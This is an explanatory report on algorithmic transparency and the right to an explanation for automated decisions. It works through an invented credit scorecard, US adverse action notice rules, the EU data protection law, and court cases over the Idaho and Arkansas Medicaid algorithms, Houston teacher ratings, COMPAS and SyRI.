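# Algorithmic transparency and the right to an explanation for automated decisions in critical systems

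## The decisions, the people affected and what each of them needs to know

Algorithmic transparency means disclosing that an organisation uses software to make or guide decisions, what data the software uses, what it is for and what results it produces. The right to an explanation is a person's narrower claim to know why the software produced a particular result about them. The subject covers decisions about loans, jobs, welfare benefits, criminal justice and medical care, as well as machinery whose failure can injure people.

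An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or in which a computed output plays a determining part even if a human signs the letter. The affected person is the person the decision is about. The developer builds the system and the deployer uses it to decide; a bank that writes its own scoring program is both. Such systems are routine in finance. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms were already using AI, up from 58% in 2022. About 55% of AI uses involved automated decision-making, according to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024). The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* still used the 2024 adoption figure in 2026, while the two regulators worked on a new survey.

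### From a record to a refusal

Take an invented lender. It starts with records of past borrowers: what they earned, how long they had held their jobs, how many payments they had missed and whether they repaid in the end. A statistical procedure then works out how much weight each input should carry if the result is to separate the borrowers who repaid from those who did not. The weights, together with the rule for combining them, are the model. This lender's model is short:

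score = 300 + 100 × monthly income in thousands of euros + 20 × years in the job − 60 × missed payments

The lender approves anyone who scores 450 or more. Past data can show how often borrowers near that score default, but someone at the lender has to set the threshold by deciding how many defaults the business will accept.

| | Monthly income (thousand euros) | Years in the job | Missed payments | Score | Outcome |
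|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 2.0 | 1 | 2 | 300 + 200 + 20 − 120 = 400 | Refused |
| Average applicant | 2.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 300 + 250 + 80 − 30 = 600 | Above the threshold |

A mistake can enter at any step. One of the missed payments may belong to somebody else with the same name, the past borrowers may have little in common with today's applicants, or the threshold may be needlessly strict. The refusal letter shows the applicant only the last step. It doesn't help much if an employee just looks at the 400 and confirms the refusal. Meaningful human review requires a trained person who sees the evidence and has the authority to change the decision.

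SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, now computes a score between 100 and 999 by adding up points for twelve criteria, and consumers see the same number as the bank. Fiedler (2026), in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, reported in March that consumers would be able to calculate it themselves. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in Germany, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), an analysis by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv). SCHUFA is the developer of the score, and the bank or phone company that decides what to do with it is the deployer.

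### Two kinds of critical system

A system can be critical because its output seriously affects someone's life. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, gives examples outside credit: software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

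"Critical" also describes systems that can physically hurt people. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, covers the computers that run dams, wastewater treatment and traffic. Machine-learning models in these systems analyze sensor data to detect early signs of failing equipment or predict when a machine will need maintenance. CISA lists lack of explainability among the risks. Engineers who cannot tell how a model produced its output have trouble diagnosing and correcting errors, and recovery takes longer.

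People in the two settings need different information. A refused borrower can wait a few days for reasons, but an operator facing an alarm has to judge, while the plant is running, whether the equipment is failing or the model has drifted (lost accuracy because conditions no longer resemble its training data). For some machinery, a good record matters more than reasons. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical automatic landing system that has fewer safety incidents than human pilots. That record is a strong argument for using the system, but it doesn't help assign blame for one bad landing, so investigators would still need to find out why it happened. Medicine belongs to both settings because a diagnostic tool can injure a patient and also decides something about a particular patient.

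### Transparency, explanation, justification and audit

The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability* notes that in ordinary speech "transparent" can describe either something one can see through or a process that is open to inspection and free from secrets. A lender could be transparent in the second sense by publishing its data sources, purposes and error rates, without explaining why it rejected a particular applicant.

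It could also give that applicant reasons while keeping its code to itself. Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, make much of this. An explanation, on their definition, is a description a person can follow of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. It should answer at least one of these questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
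- Would changing a certain factor have changed it?
- Why did two similar-looking cases come out differently, or two different ones alike?

An examiner can often find out why a system made a decision by varying the inputs and watching the output. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that this doesn't require tracing the bits through the machine, just as asking for a person's reasons doesn't require a record of their neurons.

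An explanation of one decision, which researchers call local, is also different from a global description, which covers the whole model. The invented lender's weights are global because they are the same for everybody. Explaining the 400 also requires the applicant's own figures. A global description can mislead people about a single decision. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, describes a model in which income carries half the weight overall, but credit history decided a particular application. People may want both kinds at different times. In an example from *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a doctor wants an overview of a risk-assessment system when starting to use it, and later wants the reasons for a particular patient's result.

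The loan formula is an interpretable model, simple enough that a person can follow the whole calculation. A black box is a model whose workings an observer cannot see, because they are secret or too complex. When nobody can read a model directly, engineers compute post-hoc explanations after the model has produced its output. A feature attribution gives each input a share of the output, and a counterfactual explanation states how the inputs would have had to differ to change the decision. These explanations can be plausible without being faithful, that is, without reporting what actually produced the output.

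An explanation can accurately describe how a decision was made without showing that the decision was right. A justification shows that the decision was correct under the rules that govern it. The lender can demonstrate that two missed payments lowered the applicant's score by 120 points. To justify the decision, the lender must also show that the applicant missed those payments, that 60 points for each reflects the risk, and that the law allows the lender to count them.

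Complaints about the new SCHUFA score show that publishing the points did not settle whether they were deserved. Between March and May 2026, German consumer advice centres collected accounts from people who now had access to their points. One man had more than 300,000 euros in liquid funds and no debts, and scored 695. Others objected to losing points because they had changed their electricity supplier or their bank. "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" asked one. Some wanted to know why their rating had dropped when the system changed and received only general information in reply. vzbv selected striking cases, so they don't show how common such problems are.

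Sources disagree about how much of this an explanation should include. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats explanation as one part of justification, which gives the main factors and then shows why the outcome was right and just. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, separates the two more sharply, since a justification can show that a decision was good without describing how anyone reached it. Górski wants the legal right to cover justification as well. He writes that we do not expect a judge to hand over a record of firing neurons, yet technical explanations often amount to something similar. Doshi-Velez and colleagues also bring up neurons, but to the opposite effect. Górski thinks the applicant should get the facts of the case, the legal and contractual provisions that apply and an argument connecting them. A judge who relies on an expert witness cannot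 merely report that the expert decided, and in his view a bank should not be able to justify a decision merely by citing a score.

Górski goes too far in holding that numerical weights are of no use to a consumer. With a formula as short as the lender's, the applicant can redo the sum and spot a false entry. His view is more convincing for large models, and for the question of why a given factor should count at all. His remedy also has a risk, which follows from Miller's distinction, that a deployer can write a respectable justification for a decision that software reached on quite different grounds. An affected person who wants to contest a decision as mistaken or unlawful therefore needs both the justification and a faithful explanation to check it against.

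In an audit, someone other than the team that built a system examines it against a stated standard. Auditors can look at thousands of decisions at once, which is the only way to see some faults, such as a lender approving more men than women with the same finances. The law protects certain groups from this kind of discrimination, including groups defined by race, sex or age. Deleting the protected characteristic from the data does not prevent it, because other inputs may be proxies that carry the same information. Doshi-Velez and colleagues mention shopping patterns, from which software can infer age and gender.

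### Why the workings stay hidden

In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguished three sources of opacity in systems that classify and rank people. Companies and states keep some systems secret on purpose. Other systems are opaque to most people because reading them takes technical training. And the nature and scale of machine-learning models can make them opaque even to people with that training.

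The remedies differ accordingly. If the hypothetical lender refuses to publish its formula, a court or a legislature can order it to. If it publishes the formula and the applicant cannot read it, the applicant needs a plain account or an adviser. If the lender switches to a model with thousands of interacting inputs, the applicant, and perhaps even the lender's own engineers, will not be able to follow what is disclosed, and the choice is between a simpler model and a post-hoc explanation. Applicants also have to know that a score exists before they can ask for the reasons behind it, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people often do not know that AI is being used in a way that affects them.

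### Five parties and their questions

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, reviewed more than 100 publications to list what different groups want from explanations. They sorted people into users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. Developers have been the best served. Interviews for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) showed that mainly engineers and data scientists used explanations of single outputs, to check models before release. The interviews also showed that organisations seldom passed these explanations on to the people affected. The table leaves out developers and adds the public.

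| Party | What they need to know | Why they need it | A question about the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | That software took part, what data it used about them, the reasons for their own result | To correct errors, contest the decision or improve their chances next time | Are both missed payments really mine? |
| Member of staff acting on the output | How reliable the system is in general, and the grounds for the case in hand | To know when to follow the output and when to overrule it | Is there something in this file that the score leaves out? |
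| Deployer | Accuracy, costs, limits, compliance with the law | To choose a system, get staff to use it and answer for its results | How many borrowers just above 450 default? |
| Regulator or court | Documentation, results by group, the factors behind a disputed decision | To test whether the system is lawful and establish who is responsible | Does the formula put a protected group at a disadvantage? |
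| Public | Where such systems operate, for what purpose, at what cost and under whose responsibility | To judge whether anyone should use them at all | Should time in a job affect access to credit? |

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) identifies three purposes of an explanation for the affected person, which are to understand the decision, to contest it, and to change their behaviour to get a better result later. The third depends on recourse, a change the person can actually make that would reverse the decision. In Górski's example, a loan applicant can cancel a credit card but cannot become younger. Participants in the research for *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) raised similar points without being prompted by any statute. "You need the explanation to make the appeal," said one American participant. Another observed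 that good reasons might show an appeal was unnecessary, which would also save the deployer some work.

Langer and colleagues describe loan officers, doctors and judges who may trust a system too much and miss its errors, or trust it too little and waste effort supervising it. Deployers may have limited information to pass on. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that nearly half the British financial firms using AI in the same 2024 survey had only a "partial understanding" of it. The parliamentary committee adds that developers are too free to push liability onto deployers, who often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot the risks. External regulators and auditors ask for evidence of compliance, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that this often means rigorous documentation.

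There is less evidence on what the public asks. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people for *Information That Matters*, recruiting them through a job agency and an apartment complex where most residents were retirees. Each participant had to decide whether to adopt a system, either an algorithm that predicts job seekers' prospects or a health wristband for older people, and could question the researcher first. Those who saw high risks asked what the institution intended by introducing the system, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked. Participants also asked how errors could be corrected, whether there was a right of appeal and whether the state would be spending its money well. Many of the technical questions came up only after the researchers handed out a prepared list of questions. The sample is too small to represent a country, but a list of weights would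 have answered few of the questions these people came up with themselves.

More information does not satisfy every one of these needs. A regulator may learn that a system is unfair, but the system stays unfair until someone changes it. Langer and colleagues distinguish between knowing whether an aim is met and meeting it, for every aim on their list. They also note that fully explaining a hiring test score may help later candidates game the test.

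Nobody owes reasons for every decision, because giving them takes time. Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that society expects an explanation when a decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, knowing about an error would be useful, and there is reason to suspect one. The last condition is hard for a refused applicant to meet, because someone who sees only the word "refused" cannot tell that their file contains a stranger's missed payment.

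## Reasons for credit refusals and the first limits on machine decisions, 1970 to 2015

Since Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970, borrowers refused credit in the United States have had a way to check their file for mistakes, such as another person's missed payment. The Act applies when a lender relies on outside information, typically a credit bureau's report. The lender must then name the bureau and tell the borrower about the right to a free copy of the report. It must also state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot give the reasons for it, according to the requirements reproduced on the compliance site RegAlert. Borrowers' rights therefore depend on where a record came from. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) makes this point about rental histories, which a lender can obtain in more than one way.

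The duty to give reasons comes from another statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. Congress passed it to stop lenders from discriminating against women and later extended it to cover race, religion, age and other characteristics, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, a US advocacy group. Reasons help to expose discrimination. For example, a woman refused a loan for "insufficient income" can compare her income with that of a man who was approved.

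The Federal Reserve wrote the detailed rules, Regulation B, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took them over in July 2011, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011). A lender must send its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, a Federal Reserve guide, explains that a refusal letter, which lawyers call an adverse action notice, must either include the reasons or mention the applicant's right to ask for them.

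Regulation B requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. Citing internal policy or saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough, so the invented lender could not simply write "400 points, refused". The notice about the credit report is not enough either. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the bureau's official commentary, gives the example of an applicant whose report shows overdue debts. If those debts led to the refusal, the lender has to say so, and also say that it used a report.

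### Turning points into reasons

Lenders were already using statistical scores in the 1970s, mostly scorecards, which award points for each input and add them up. To find the reasons for a refusal, the lender compares the applicant's points on each input with those of a reference applicant and lists the largest shortfalls. If an input has weight *w*, the applicant's value is *x* and the reference value is *r*, the shortfall is *w* × (*r* − *x*). In the invented lender's scorecard, the shortfall for missed payments is −60 × (0.5 − 2) = 90 points.

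| Input | Applicant's points | Average applicant's points | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −120 | −30 | 90 |
| Years in the job | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| Monthly income | 200 | 250 | 50 |
| Total, with the starting 300 | 400 | 600 | 200 |

The shortfalls add up to the 200 points that separate the two applicants, because the formula only adds. The lender turns each shortfall into a reason code, a stock phrase such as "length of employment", and prints the codes in order. Regulation B does not set a number of reasons, but the commentary states that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

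The reasons given in the letter can depend on the choice of reference applicant. Under the commentary, the lender may compare the applicant with the average of all applicants, as in the table, or with the average of those who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose that people who barely pass at this lender earn 1,800 euros a month, have spent two years in their job and have missed one payment. They score 300 + 180 + 40 − 60 = 460. The applicant scores 60 points lower than they do on missed payments and 20 lower on time in the job, but 20 higher on income, so income is no longer listed as a reason. Both letters would be lawful, but they would give the applicant different ideas about what to improve.

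The reasons a lender gives for refusing credit must accurately describe factors that the system scored, and the lender cannot omit a principal one because it looks odd. The commentary's example is "age of automobile", which a lender must disclose even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. If an employee also reviews the file, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. An applicant who passes the scoring stage but is turned down by an employee is entitled to the employee's reasons, while an applicant with a borderline score who is refused after both stages should get reasons from both.

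For the applicant in the example, the most useful line is "missed payments", because it gives them a reason to order the free report, where they may find that one of the two missed payments belongs to somebody else. Removing it would raise the score by 60 points to 460 and reverse the refusal. The letter does not have to include the 60 points or the 50-point shortfall, so the applicant would have to start the correction without knowing that it would be enough.

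### France and the 1995 Directive

European legislators began by regulating the machine's part in the decision. France's law of 6 January 1978 on computing, files and freedoms covered every trade and the state. Article 2, in the text published by the French Senate, barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's conduct on automated processing that described their profile or personality. Government bodies and companies could use such processing, but not as the sole basis for a decision that assessed someone's conduct. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the data and reasoning used in automated processing whose results were used against them.

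Few countries copied it. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, names only Portugal and Spain, which passed their versions in 1991 and 1992. The European Community then took up the idea in Directive 95/46/EC, the data protection law that member states had to write into their legislation. The European Commission gave two reasons while drafting the directive. The first was that institutions that decided solely from a person's "data shadow" would deprive that person of any influence on the outcome. The second was that computer results looked so objective that human decision-makers might give them too much weight and abdicate their responsibility.

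Article 15 of the Directive granted a right not to be subject to certain decisions, and Bygrave counts four conditions that all had to hold:

- someone, or some program, had taken a decision about the person
- the decision had legal effects or significantly affected them
- it rested solely on automated processing
- the processing was meant to evaluate personal aspects, such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work

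A loan refusal based on a scorecard could meet all four conditions of Article 15. A cash machine's refusal to pay out from an empty account would not, in Bygrave's view, because nobody has evaluated the customer's character. The article covered only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Bygrave argues that a decision is still fully automated if an employee signs it without actively assessing the result. An employee who does assess the result takes the decision outside Article 15, even if they nearly always follow the score.

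Article 12 added a right to know the logic involved in automated processing, at least for the decisions that Article 15 covered. Bygrave infers that organisations had to understand their own systems and keep documents ready that showed at least which categories of data the systems used and what role each played. On paper this went further than the American letter, which lists factors but not how they affected the decision.

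There were wide exceptions. An organisation could take a fully automated decision in connection with a contract if it granted the person's request or provided suitable safeguards, such as a chance for the person to give their point of view. National law could authorise other automated decisions, also with safeguards. The Commission had credit scoring in mind when it explained an earlier draft in 1992. It said banks could approve loans by score alone, but after a low score they should protect the applicant's interests, for instance by withholding the final answer until someone had done a "flesh and blood" study of the case.

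Even after a successful objection, the organisation only had to review the criteria behind the decision critically, and it could keep them. Member states could ban such decisions, as Belgium did, or leave people to object for themselves. People who never learn that a program refused them are unlikely to object. Bygrave compared the right to a house of cards because it fell if any one of the four conditions failed, and he thought common practices of the time could easily topple it. The European research network FIDIS later looked for case law on Article 15 and found none.

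A German case shows how both articles could fail at once. The credit bureau SCHUFA gave a person who had been refused a car loan the data it held on them, but would not reveal its scoring method. According to the law firm Hunton, Germany's Federal Court of Justice had to decide whether SCHUFA must disclose how it weighed the factors and which reference groups it used. The court sided with SCHUFA on 28 January 2014. The trade association BIIA reports that the court recognised the calculation method as a trade secret worth protecting. The court also held that computing a score was not an automated decision as long as a person at the bank then decided on the loan. SCHUFA therefore did not have to explain the weights because it did not make the decision, and neither did the bank, because it did not compute the score.

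An American lender in the same position would have had to send the applicant its principal reasons. These would not have included the weights either, but they would have given the applicant something to check. The EU later replaced the Directive with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Future of Privacy Forum (2022) notes that Article 22 of the GDPR descends from Article 15 of the Directive and the French law.

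### Credit notices after machine learning

The scorecard method relies on each input having its own points, but in many machine-learning models the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose the invented lender's new model takes off a further 40 points from applicants who have both missed at least two payments and spent less than two years in their job. The applicant's score drops to 360. If the lender assigns the 40 points to time in the job, that shortfall rises from 60 to 100 and becomes the first reason. If it assigns them to missed payments, that shortfall rises to 130 and time in the job stays second. There is no arithmetical reason to prefer either choice, and the applicant would not learn from either letter that the combination caused the extra loss. The lender could report the combination as a separate reason if the model had only one such rule, but this is much harder when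 a model has thousands.

The CFPB addressed the problem in May 2022 in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03*, on credit decisions made with complex algorithms. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the circular held that lenders owed applicants specific reasons even if their models did not allow the lenders to identify those reasons accurately. A lender that could not extract the reasons would have to use a different model. The bureau observed that law-abiding companies had long used advanced computation and "have been able to provide the rationales for their credit decisions", as quoted in Orrick's *CFPB reminds creditors of ECOA adverse action notice requirements* (2022).

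A second circular, in 2023, dealt with sample forms, such as the letter in Regulation B on which lenders tick their reasons for refusing credit. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2008), the choices include "Length of employment" and "Temporary or irregular employment". The circular warned lenders not to tick the nearest box when the real reason was missing from the list. A reason is more likely to be missing when a model uses data that no one had in mind in the 1970s.

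CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 guidance documents that the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, withdrew together. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* quotes Vought as writing that withdrawal was "not necessarily final" but that the bureau should not rely on the documents in the meantime.

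The duty survived because the circulars had only interpreted it. Regulation B still requires lenders to give specific principal reasons, and nothing in the commentary exempts lenders that use complex models from accurately describing the factors scored. But lenders and borrowers no longer have a plain statement from the regulator that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from this duty.

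The CFPB then changed Regulation B itself. It proposed amendments in November 2025 and adopted them on 22 April 2026 with few changes, after receiving more than 60,000 comments. They took effect on 21 July. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists three subjects: unintended discrimination, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The section on adverse action notices was not among them, as NCLC confirms. (A separate 2026 rule revises the data that lenders must collect on small-business loans.)

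The first change nevertheless affects what a borrower can do with the reasons. Since 1977, Regulation B had recognised an "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not meet as well by less harmful means. The new text states that the Act does not provide for such a test. A neutral criterion is now unlawful under the regulation only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or harm a group.

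The CFPB says it had to bring the regulation into line with the statute's wording. NCLC replies that the Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, the same phrase the Supreme Court praised when it accepted the effects test for employment in 1971. NCLC adds that Congress amended the Act repeatedly without objecting to fifty years of consistent interpretation. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in Washington to overturn the rule. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that two other organisations filed a further suit in Massachusetts on 29 October. Mortgage applicants can still bring claims based on effects under the Fair Housing Act, and some states allow them for other loans.

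### What the notices achieve

The best argument for the American model is that it requires little effort from the applicant. The letter is short and arrives within a month, and people can check most of the reasons against their own records. An examiner with the scorecard and the reference averages can redo the calculation and see whether the lender listed the right factors. The duty is also binding, since federal examiners inspect banks and borrowers can sue under the Act, which allows punitive damages and lawyers' fees for discrimination claims. Article 15 gave Europeans a more ambitious right, but it led to very few court cases. Other lawmakers have built on the American notice, and Colorado's AI law accepts the federal version for credit. That law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

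Critics can fairly object that the reasons give borrowers too little information. Under the commentary, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short, and need not explain how or why a factor counted. Borrowers who want to improve their chances need to know how much each factor matters and how far below the threshold they fell. The SCHUFA score introduced in 2026 gives consumers more detail, including their points for every criterion. Stock phrases also describe complex models badly, as the extra 40-point penalty shows, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether a lender gave the real reasons or merely convenient ones.

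A lender's stated reason for refusing credit can be accurate and still be unfair. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records could serve as proxies in lending, PYMNTS reports. "Length of employment" is an acceptable entry on the sample form, and the invented lender could truthfully send it to every applicant who changed jobs or took time out to raise children. If most of them were women, each letter would still look in order, and only an audit would reveal the pattern. Regulation B stopped treating such a pattern alone as grounds for a claim in July 2026. In late November 2026 the advocacy group Better Markets criticized new AI guidance from another federal bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. The group says the guidance ignores the fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's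 *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

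## Secret scoring systems before the courts, 2013 to 2020

The American duty to give reasons for refusing credit applies to lenders. When a state agency cuts a disabled person's care or a school district dismisses a teacher, the person affected must rely on other law, usually the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids states from taking away life, liberty or property without due process of law. Courts treat many benefits and public jobs as property. Under the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, judges decide what procedure the state owes someone by weighing what the person could lose, the risk of a mistake, how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government.

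The due-process argument for disclosure is based on the risk of mistakes. A person who can't see how an agency calculated a figure can't show that it is wrong, so a hearing is of little use to them.

### Home care in Idaho and Arkansas

Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for disabled adults in Idaho to live at home instead of in an institution. An assessor interviews each person once a year and enters the answers into a spreadsheet, which computes the person's budget. Around 2011 the state introduced a new formula, and some budgets fell by as much as 42%, according to *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. Richard Eppink, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho, asked the state why. The state replied that the formula was a trade secret, according to Eppink's account in *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking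 Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case* (Stanley, 2017). The ACLU sued in January 2012, and within weeks the judge ordered the state to disclose the formula.

The formula was about as simple as the invented lender's. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho described how the software started from a constant and added or subtracted a fixed sum for each answer. One plaintiff's budget began like this, in dollars:

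24,476.75 (constant) − 3,190.68 (age) + 8,881.87 (living situation) …

The formula's arithmetic was easy to follow, but the formula was based on bad data. Idaho started with 3,512 records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. After further losses, the statistical software could use only 733. One participant's record showed a budget of $24 million. State staff estimated that the formula gave too little to between 10% and 15% of participants. They knew the formula needed recalibrating every year but had never done it. Idaho had once let an employee reconsider the computed budget, and 62% of budgets rose after that review, but the state then abolished the review.

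In March 2016 Judge B. Lynn Winmill held that a tool this unreliable deprived people of their property arbitrarily. He also found the appeals unfair. Managers could raise a budget only for reasons of "health and safety", a phrase nobody had defined, and they did not explain their refusals. Nearly 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator to help them. Winmill ordered the state to test and improve the tool, define its standard and find a competent helper for everyone who appealed.

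Later in the year of the ruling, the state agreed in a settlement to build a new system, but ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case page updated in November 2025, reports that Idaho has yet to introduce a fair one. The court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the process. *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (Lutz, 2023) reports that a year earlier another judge had told the state to release the manual for its new assessment tool to people who appealed, or find a different vendor.

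In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home care a person needed. Bradley Ledgerwood, an alderman with cerebral palsy, received 56 hours a week under a nurse's assessment, as *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020) recounts. In January 2016 the state switched to an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups. Officials argued that the old system invited favouritism, but recipients pointed out that nobody had produced evidence of it. Ledgerwood and others alleged that the switch cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017).

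A lawsuit revealed the reason for some of these cuts. The Markup (2020) reported that the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people. Each of them had seen only their own total. The state had missed the error, and people found it only once they had access to the system's workings and a motive to check them.

The Arkansas courts stopped the algorithm without deciding whether it was accurate. A federal judge ruled in 2016 that the state had not given recipients adequate notice of the change, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016). In May 2018 a state judge barred the algorithm's use for everyone in the programme because the public notice of the new rule had not described the nature and significance of the change, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services'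 *Court Ordered Information*. That duty requires the state to inform the public before a rule takes effect, but not to give individuals reasons for their own results.

The department then had the legislature approve an emergency rule. The trial judge held the department in contempt, but the state's supreme court overturned that finding, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court order*. From 2019 Arkansas used another, simpler algorithmic system. It classified 30% of the people in the programme as ineligible for any care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the lawyers who opposed the system. Many lost their care before they could appeal, and a second lawsuit ended in a settlement in 2023.

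### Teachers' ratings in Houston

Houston's school district rated teachers by the growth in their students' test scores. A private company, SAS, calculated the ratings with a program called EVAAS. Roughly, the program took the difference between the average growth of a teacher's students and the state average, then divided it by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference could vary by chance. Teachers who scored below −2 were rated "well below" average, so teachers at −2.01 and −1.99 were in different categories even though their scores weren't meaningfully different.

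The Houston school district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS, the company that calculated the teachers' scores, would not reveal its code or equations to them or to the district. The district did not check the scores. The teachers' union sued in 2014. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas noted that the union's expert could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access than any teacher had. The district admitted that mistakes could occur but would not promptly correct them. To recalculate one teacher's score, it would have had to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change every other teacher's score.

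Judge Stephen Smith compared the teachers with two air traffic controllers whom the government had dismissed over a drug test. The laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court overturned the dismissals in 1982. Smith thought the teachers had the stronger case in one respect, because laboratories have an accepted way to detect cocaine but there is no agreed way to measure good teaching. He ruled in May 2017 that the teachers' due-process claim could go to trial.

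The judge dismissed their other claims. The teachers had argued that EVAAS was too biased and volatile to be a rational way to judge anyone, but the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". The teachers could therefore insist on checking whether SAS had calculated their scores correctly, but not on a better measure. In the terms used earlier, the court protected their access to an explanation but required very little justification.

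The case never reached trial. In October 2017 the district agreed to stop using the system and to pay $237,000 in legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The American Federation of Teachers said the agreement ended dismissals based on the scores in Houston, because no contractor was willing or able to meet the court's standard.

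### A risk score at sentencing

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe. The scores, shown as three bars on a scale of one to ten, rated Loomis as having a high risk of reoffending. The judge cited them as one reason for ruling out probation and imposed consecutive terms of four and seven years, with six of the eleven years in confinement.

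Northpointe would not disclose how it weighed the inputs. Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of the scores, that they described groups of offenders instead of him, and that they took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he had seen the same report as the judge and could have corrected any wrong answers about his record. The report listed 21 such questions and answers, including one that gave him 12 previous arrests.

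This protects a defendant against a false entry but not against a bad weight. The hypothetical loan applicant is in the same position if the lender shows the two missed payments but hides the 60 points for each. In Loomis's case, the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. His lawyers thought it counted as a risk factor, while the state thought the program only compared men with other men.

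The court barred judges from using the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and from treating it as the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report containing a score must include a warning that the method is secret, that the score identifies groups rather than individuals, that no one has validated it for Wisconsin, that some studies suggest it overstates the risk posed by minority offenders, and that its makers did not design it for sentencing. Whether it does overstate that risk was later disputed in a large statistical literature.

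A judge who reads these warnings knows to be careful but not how much to discount a score of eight. The justices had trouble assessing the scores too. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The court had also turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief, which she called a mistake. She cited research in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests performed as well as COMPAS, which suggests that courts could have used a score that everyone in the courtroom could calculate.

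### Fraud profiles and averaged incomes

The Dutch government used System Risk Indication (SyRI) to look for people likely to be committing benefit or tax fraud. A law in force from 2014 allowed municipalities, the tax authority and benefit agencies to pool their records on the residents of an area, in 17 categories including work, debts and housing. A risk model then flagged people worth investigating. The government did not tell them they had been flagged, and it kept the model and its indicators secret.

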